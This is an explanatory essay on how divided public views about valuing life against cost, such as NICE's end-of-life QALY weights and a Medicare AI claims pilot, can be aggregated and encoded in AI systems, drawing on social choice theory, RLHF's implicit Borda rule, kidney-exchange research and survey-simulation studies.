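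The delays are better documented. One request went unanswered for 83 days, according to EFF. A report from Senator Cantwell's office cites a survey of Washington state hospitals, in which procedures that used to take about two weeks took four to eight weeks just to get approval. The hospitals said they increasingly scheduled care by when approval arrived instead of by clinical need. Cantwell opposes the trial and hospitals dislike the paperwork, but CMS's own letters describe similar problems. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* reports that CMS challenged four of the six contractors over backlogs, missing letters or patterns of refusals within three months of the launch. The companies that replied mostly blamed the rushed start.

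AI may have had little to do with some of these failures. Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until it was. Outsiders can't easily check what the other systems do. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* reports that each company runs its own proprietary algorithm, and that neither CMS nor Humata, one of the companies, would disclose the logic behind Humata's algorithm. The same patient could get different answers in Texas and Ohio, and outsiders couldn't tell why. In a June 2026 letter published by Representative DelBene's office (2026), House Democrats complained that CMS had released no comprehensive data on the trial.

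Congress never approved the arrangement. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS should have submitted the trial to lawmakers before it took effect. CMS's parent department had argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO replied that a new procedure can change which claims succeed, even when the criteria stay the same. That reasoning applies well beyond Medicare, because a tool that only applies existing rules still affects who gets care through the evidence it requires and the time it takes. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a proposal to repeal the trial. The temporary law that funds the trial expires on 11 December 2026, so Congress could still stop it.

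The trial doesn't currently cover cancer drugs, but a 2025 planning document obtained by EFF lists cancer treatment, scans and air ambulances as possible additions. Wrongly refusing a steroid injection for back pain usually leads to more pain and a second request, but a patient with 12 months to live has less time to get a wrong refusal corrected.

Defenders of the trial also reasonably point out that some doctors bill Medicare for expensive procedures that don't help and can harm patients, and that a contractor that earns the same whatever it decides has little reason to look hard for waste. But Medicare could pay contractors for accuracy rather than for refusals, for example by having independent clinicians check a random sample of decisions and penalising wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals equally.

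For our cancer drug, the most defensible tool for an insurer would check the claim against criteria that the insurer or the law had already published. It would approve clear cases immediately and send the rest to a clinician with no financial stake in the answer. If the criteria don't specify whether three months is enough, the insurer should have to decide that publicly, for all its members, before the tool refuses anyone.

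### What the developers say

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The document is now organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, businesses that build on its models direct them within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

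This fits the first role well, because the patient is the user and the intent is hers. It also fits the third, where the analyst's instructions include the agency's weights. In the second role, the insurer builds the application and its staff use it, while the patient is only someone the work affects. Human intent gives little guidance when the two sides want opposite things. Under the Spec, models should attend to the circumstances of people like her and follow professional norms, which gives her some protection but no say over the weights.

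Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave and why, supports a similar conclusion. It tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Businesses may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against them. Claude should also care about other people its actions affect, such as a patient whose claim is under review. But she isn't a user, so the strongest protections don't clearly cover her.

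Neither document gives a number for trading life against cost, and it would be worrying if one did. But they offer little help with hard cases, such as a drug that adds three bad months of life at £40,000 per QALY. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers.

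Letting an AI system complete a task, such as driving a car, is different from letting it govern people. Reviewing claims falls between the two. Checking one file is a task, but applying the same reading of "necessary" to every file in a state comes close to setting policy. Having a human sign each refusal doesn't change that if the reviewer nearly always agrees with the software, so the people in charge need to control the criteria as well as the final decision.

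### When the majority may be wrong

The principle that an agency should use publicly set weights doesn't settle how closely those weights should follow public opinion. Some preferences seem to be poor guides even when most people hold them.

Prejudice is the hardest case because people disagree about what counts as prejudice. In the kidney experiment by Hosseini and colleagues, most people passed over the patient whose habit might have caused the illness. Some would call that a fair view about responsibility, and others would call it a dislike of addicts. A preference about race would be easier to exclude, but surveys rarely show why someone favours one patient over another. Some participants in NICE's 2025 dialogue feared a backlash against helping disadvantaged groups. They may not have been prejudiced themselves, but a rule based on their answers would still accommodate other people's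 prejudice.

The case for counting every preference is that filtering requires someone to decide which ones to exclude. If the developer removes the views it considers prejudiced, it presents what is partly its own morality as the public's. Experts have also been wrong about which opinions are respectable. The case for filtering is that a health service has a duty to each patient, including the unpopular ones, and a patient who loses out because others look down on people like her has a legitimate complaint. We think the case for filtering is stronger when the filter is a short public list that a legislature or court can change, and much weaker when a company applies it privately during training.

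Ignorance is easier to deal with, since organisers can explain opportunity cost and ask people again, as NICE did in its dialogue. But people who understand the budget may still want to spend more on those who are dying, and that preference doesn't come from ignorance.

Everyone has a personal stake in how life is traded against cost, so self-interest can't be a reason to discard someone's answer. The cancer patient wants the drug, and the healthy taxpayer wants lower taxes. A better approach is to ask people to choose a rule before they know which patient they will be, as Pratt and Zeckhauser do when they judge public spending. Someone who might have the cancer, or might need the care that the drug displaces, has to take both seriously. People would no longer be arguing for their own treatment, though they could still disagree because some worry more than others about the worst outcome.

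Rights and laws prevent a majority from making some choices. Most people favour the young over the old when gains are equal, but the law bars Medicare from using research in a way that values extending an elderly person's life less than extending a younger person's. Supporters believe rights exist to protect people who would be outvoted. A legal right also gives an AI system a firmer rule to follow than a survey does, and gives older patients a way to complain.

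Critics answer that banning one way of comparing patients doesn't create more money. Congress kept the cost-per-QALY threshold out of Medicare, but CMS still has to decide which claims to pay, and its contractors now make some of those decisions with private algorithms. A right can also block a trade that almost everyone would accept on reflection, including the people it protects. An 80-year-old, for example, may want a grandchild treated first. These are good reasons to write such limits narrowly and let elected lawmakers revise them. They don't justify letting a tool ignore a limit because survey respondents disagreed with it, since the patient it refused would lose a legal protection that no one had voted to remove.

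## How can a divided public's values be combined and written into an AI system?

Once an agency has decided whose values count, it still has to combine thousands of different answers into one number. The method it uses, called the aggregation rule, can determine whether patients get a drug even if nobody's opinion changes.

Suppose 40% of the public want a weight of 1 for dying patients, 35% want 1.2 and 25% want 3. The table shows the results of combining these answers under three common rules, at a threshold of £35,000.

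| Aggregation rule | Weight | Highest acceptable cost per QALY | Drug at £45,000 per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.57 | About £55,000 | Passes |
| Median | 1.2 | £42,000 | Fails |
| Most common answer | 1 | £35,000 | Fails |

The drug passes only if the weight is at least about 1.29, so 75% of people would refuse it by their own weights. An agency that used the mean weight would still fund it.

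### What each rule rewards

The mean's main attraction is that it reflects how much extra weight people want, not just whether they want any. But it also rewards exaggeration. If the 25% asked for 10 instead of 3, the mean would rise to 3.32 and the limit to about £116,000. If instead the 40% pretended to want a weight of 0, the mean would fall to 1.17 and the drug would fail.

The mean also depends on which patient the question treats as the standard. If researchers asked how much an ordinary patient's QALY counts compared with a dying patient's, the same people would answer 1, 0.83 and 0.33, with a mean of 0.775. That corresponds to a weight of 1.29 for the dying patient and lowers the limit from about £55,000 to £45,200. The median weight for the dying patient is 1.2 whichever way the question is asked.

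The median is also hard to manipulate. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of three people who rate an AI system's answer at 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. If the first person reports a 0 instead, the mean drops from 5 to 4, closer to their true rating of 3, but the median stays at 6. Lying never helps under the median, as long as each person only wants the result to be close to their own view.

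If people prefer weights closer to their own, the median would also win a majority vote against any other weight. In the example, 60% would choose 1.2 over 1, and 75% would choose it over 3. But the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, so it would be the same if the 25% sincerely wanted a weight of 30. It can also change suddenly. If slightly more than 10% of the public moved from 1.2 to 1, the median would fall to 1. Changing the answer options in the 2019 survey for NICE shifted opinion by about that much.

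Adopting the most common answer is the weakest way to combine people's values, because it leaves out what the other 60% want and depends on how the survey groups the answers. If the only options were "no extra weight" and "some extra weight", the second would win by 60 to 40.

### The voting rule hidden in training

Developers of language models usually ask people for choices rather than numbers. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two answers to the same question. The developers fit a scoring model to these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The scoring model usually predicts choices with the same formula used to analyze discrete choice experiments, with each answer's score in place of a patient's.

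The scoring model has to give each answer a single score, even when people disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the model then ranks answers by Borda count, which here is the average share of people who prefer an answer to each of the others.

Fitting the model raises an answer's score when the answer wins more often than predicted and lowers it when the answer wins less often, until its average predicted win rate equals its average actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answer that wins most often on average gets the highest score. Developers chose this statistical method to predict people's choices, but it also acts as a voting rule that ranks answers by their average win rate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying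 equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

Suppose the three answers are weights of 1, 1.2 and 3. If people prefer the weight closest to their own, the Borda counts are 57.5%, 67.5% and 25%, so 1.2 wins, as it does under the median. But under the Borda count, the 40% who want 1 can get it by lying. If they claim to prefer 3 to 1.2, the count for 1.2 drops to 47.5% and 1 wins.

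Near-duplicate answers can also change the result. Suppose 55% of people prefer an answer that recommends comfort care to one that recommends a life-extending drug. A developer then adds a clumsier version of the drug answer, which everyone ranks just below the original. Comfort care beats either version with 55%, so its Borda count is 55%. The original drug answer gets 45% against comfort care and 100% against its copy, so its Borda count is the average, 72.5%. Training now favours the drug, although most people still prefer comfort care. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so this could easily happen in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but somebody still has to define how similar answers must be to count.

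Borda count also doesn't account for how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention them less. The students who need the money lose much more than the majority gains. Comparisons about care near death could fail dying patients in the same way if few of the people making them had been seriously ill. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that following whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

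More training can then turn a narrow majority into near-unanimity. In the standard theory, this training multiplies the model's odds of giving one answer over another by exp(β × the difference in scores), where β measures how hard the developers push towards high scores. If 55% of people prefer one of two answers, the scores differ by about 0.2. A model that starts with equal odds will then give the majority's answer 55% of the time when β is 1, 88% when it is 10 and 98% when it is 20. This may help explain why models nearly always gave the same answer to dilemmas that split doctors.

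The Borda result assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every answer. Real scoring models have to generalise, and Halpern and colleagues report a proof that some of them can rank one answer below another even when everyone prefers the first. Many developers also replace each split of opinion with the majority's choice before training. The voting rule then ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, however narrowly, which can change whose view prevails.

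### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose their aggregation rule deliberately, using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences. In one proposal, a jury ranks several answers to each question, and the developers combine the rankings with a named voting rule and train on the result. In another, a model learns to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, and the developers use a stated formula to combine the predicted ratings of a representative sample of people. In both cases, people who dislike the outcome can see the rule and argue for another one.

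Picking a rule isn't easy, though. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options, and three respectable voting rules each put a different option first. Most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless it always follows one person's preferences.

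Choosing a single value weight is easier. If people prefer weights closer to their own, majority preferences can't form a cycle like this, and the median is a good choice. Cycles can occur again when the public has to choose a whole policy, with separate weights for severity, age and quality of life. Someone who cares most about age may accept a poor rule on severity to get the right rule on age, and there may be no policy that a majority prefers to each of the others.

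Developers can also write down principles for a model to follow, but somebody has to combine people's views on which principles to include and decide what happens when the principles conflict. *Accounting for Context* (2026) identifies a further problem. Many ways of pooling moral preferences from different situations can rank one option below another even when everyone prefers the first. The paper compares this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when researchers combine the groups.

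Some recent methods don't combine people's preferences into a single score. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to choose an answer, or a random mixture of answers, that no other mixture would beat on average. Halpern and colleagues report that, in the worst case, this loses about as little total welfare as any method can with only one anonymous comparison per person. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the model varies its answers. But if one answer beats all the others, even by 55 to 45, the model gives that answer every time, so people who are consistently in the minority never get the answer they prefer.

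Asking people better questions may help more than finding a better formula for combining their answers. According to the same survey of the field, one comparison per person can't distinguish a public that hardly cares from one split evenly between strong opposing views, but two can under certain assumptions.

### Keeping several viewpoints

A system doesn't always need to combine people's values into one answer. Halpern and colleagues list several alternatives, drawing partly on the 2024 *Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* by Sorensen and colleagues. A system can present a range of reasonable answers, adapt to the values a user states, or vary its answers so that each view appears roughly in proportion to how many people hold it.

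Adapting to the user's values suits an assistant that advises one patient, but an assistant that always reflects her existing views may never mention a good reason to change them. Presenting several views suits a tool for an analyst who is preparing a decision. For the £45,000 drug, the tool could report that the drug passes at a weight of 3 but fails at 1 and 1.2, and show how many people support each weight.

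The agency still has to decide whether to fund the drug. If it funded the drug for a random quarter of patients because a quarter of the public wanted it funded, people with the same cancer would get different treatment for no medical reason. Most supporters of the drug would probably dislike that too. A country also can't easily split into groups with their own weights, because everyone draws on the same budget.

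Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a more modest use of disagreement. Their scoring model estimates a range of scores for each answer, and a wide range suggests that people judged the answer differently. They tested it on a dataset in which some comparisons rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the answers explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when the researchers used each kind of comparison alone, but 53% when they mixed the two. A health system could use a similar warning to send contested cases to a person.

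### From survey answers to kidneys

One of the most complete attempts to put public values into an algorithm concerns kidney exchange. Some patients have a relative or friend who would give them a kidney but isn't a medical match. An exchange finds swaps in which one patient's donor gives to a second patient, whose donor gives to the first. Swaps can also involve more than two pairs, and countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom use algorithms to find the best combination of swaps.

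For *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues first asked 100 people online which patient features should or shouldn't affect who gets a kidney. Age was the most popular, with 80 responses in favour and 10 against, though the researchers had given it as an example. Health habits and general health came next. Few people brought up dependants or criminal records.

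Another 289 people then compared every pair of eight kinds of patient, who differed in age, drinking and whether they had skin cancer in remission. Researchers later gave the same choices to language models. They turned the 8,092 human choices into scores using a statistical model that developers also use to train language models. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank got a score of 1, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission got 0.0028. The eight kinds of patient ranked in the same order by score as by average win rate, as the Borda result predicts.

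Finally, they changed the matching algorithm. It first found the largest number of patients who could get a kidney. If several combinations reached that number, it chose the one with the highest total score. It never gave up a transplant to help a patient with a higher score, because the survey hadn't asked whether one such patient should come before two others.

The team ran 20 simulations of five years each. The old and new algorithms both found matches for about 61.7% of patients, but under the new one, patients with the highest score got a match nearly twice as often as those with the lowest. Almost all of this difference was among patients who were hard to match because of their own blood type or their donor's. For everyone else, public opinion about age and drinking had little effect.

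Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones between 0.993 and 1, in the same order, had almost no effect on who got a kidney. The size of the scores therefore hardly matters when they only break ties, but it would matter if they were used as value weights. The original scores would then make one patient of the first kind worth about 361 of the last, even though they measure how predictably people chose one patient over another. Freedman and colleagues make the same point about the top two kinds of patient, and they don't recommend using their scores in a real exchange. NICE's rule depends on the size of the weights, since 1.2 and 1.7 set very different price limits, so it would need a survey that varied how much each patient gains.

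### When people change their answers

The kidney study asked each person about each pair only once. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) repeated some questions of this kind in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When one patient was clearly the better choice, people gave the same answer about 99% of the time. In controversial cases, they gave a different answer from their usual one 10% to 18% of the time, and only five of the 52 people in the larger study never changed their answer to any of the six repeated questions.

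Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers, because in the controversial cases they took longer over answers that differed from their usual one. Answers changed most when the person's other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. The researchers also trained a separate model on each session of each person. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of possible cases, compared with 73% for models of two different people, even though the models of different people were trained on more data.

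In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues found similar instability among 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, and models were worse at predicting the choices of people whose answers were unstable. Some people seemed to adopt simpler rules over time, while others varied without any clear pattern. An AI system should arguably follow a changed answer if the person has thought again but ignore it if they were tired, and choices alone can't reliably distinguish the two.

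*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people about who should get a kidney. Four changed their minds while explaining their decisions, and six were unsure about some of their decisions. Half used cut-offs or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't capture, such as ignoring a feature until it passes a certain level. Seventeen wanted AI to be used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

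Value weights are hard to measure because a weight is the point at which a person can't decide between two patients, and answers are least stable there. Random changes in answers can also bias the results of a large sample. If 15% of answers to a two-way question flip at random, a view that 25% of people hold will appear in 32.5% of the answers. Asking some people the same question twice would let researchers estimate this error and correct for it.

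### Can simulated respondents replace a survey?

A language model can answer thousands of survey questions in an afternoon, while a survey like NICE's takes years. In *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models*, Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar (2025) tested whether models could predict the answers to a survey in which 561 people in the UK chose between home heating options. They gave each model information about a respondent and had it predict which of three options that person chose. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, was right 77% of the time on average, which they considered too low for practical use. The respondent's earlier choices were the most useful information, and adding more background could make the predictions worse.

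Even with 77% accuracy, the overall result could be far off. If 40% of people support a policy and all the mistakes go in one direction, a simulated yes-or-no survey could show support as low as 17% or as high as 63%. The models in that test are now old, and newer ones may predict heating choices better.

Newer models still misrepresent some moral views. Hosseini and colleagues treated the model in each conversation as a new participant in the original kidney study. Most people had given the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit, but the models mostly opted to pick the patient at random. They did the same in versions about lung cancer and hip replacement. An agency relying on these simulated participants would have concluded that the public wanted a lottery.

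Dickerson and colleagues found in their own kidney tests that running one model many times doesn't reproduce the range of views in a varied public. Giving models a few examples of a person's choices didn't help them recover that person's preferences either. Even predicting individual choices well wouldn't be enough, because a value weight is a trade-off, and reasoning made GPT-5.4 worse at matching how people trade money against life.

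Simulated respondents can still help find confusing questions before real people see them. To replace a survey, they would have to match new human answers on the question at hand, including how many people hold each view, and checking that requires a survey. Even if they matched perfectly, people may not accept a rule about whose life to extend if nobody asked them.

### Rules for designers from the health agencies' record

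Health agencies have already made many of the mistakes that designers of AI systems could make. Their experience supports six rules, although none transfers perfectly to AI.

An agency should state the weight and which patients and benefits it covers before the system advises on any case. NICE's 2009 advice gave no number, and the weight of 1.7 emerged from the price of one kidney cancer drug. Unlike a committee, a language model may not multiply by 1.2 even when its instructions say to. It is safer to have the model extract costs and health gains from the evidence and an ordinary formula apply the weight. Somebody still has to check that the model doesn't estimate gains more generously for some patients than for others.

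The system should also show who loses, since learning about opportunity cost made many participants in NICE's 2025 dialogue less comfortable with extra weight. At the government's benchmark of £15,000 per QALY, funding a drug that costs £45,000 per QALY means other patients lose three QALYs for each one gained. This calculation works for the NHS because its budget is fixed. A chatbot with users in dozens of countries has no single budget, and money that a private insurer saves may never reach another patient. In those cases the system should admit that it can't identify the losers rather than invent an opportunity cost.

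Designers need more than one method to measure public values, because the answer options in the 2019 survey for NICE determined which patient respondents favoured. They also need more than one method to measure a model's value weights, since clearer wording greatly reduced the gap between nationalities in GPT-4o's choices. Repeating a question a thousand times is still only one method, even if the model always gives the same answer, so the tests should vary the wording, the order and the type of question.

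People should then see the policy their answers produce and say whether they accept it, because most of Rowen's respondents rejected the priority for dying patients that their choices implied. In the invented public above, a vote on the £45,000 drug would have immediately exposed the problem with the mean. NICE can print its rule in a short table, but nobody can read the rule inside a trained model, so the public would have to judge a sample of the model's decisions. That sample might leave out the cases they would object to most.

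After launch, the agency should track the average weight in use, as NICE does for its severity modifier. A busy claims tool could make enough decisions in a day to detect a small change in the average, which takes NICE years. But NICE's committees record the weight they apply, while the agency would have to infer a model's weight from its choices. The average can also stay the same while some patients gain at the expense of others, so the agency should check it separately by age, disability and diagnosis. It should also weight the average by patients or by money, rather than count every decision equally, as NICE does.

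Finally, the weight needs a review date. England's end-of-life premium lasted 13 years, even though researchers in NICE's Decision Support Unit questioned its basis in the first year. A review date is enough for a written rule, but a developer can change a model's behaviour overnight, so the agency should also repeat its tests before every update and keep the previous version running until the new one passes.
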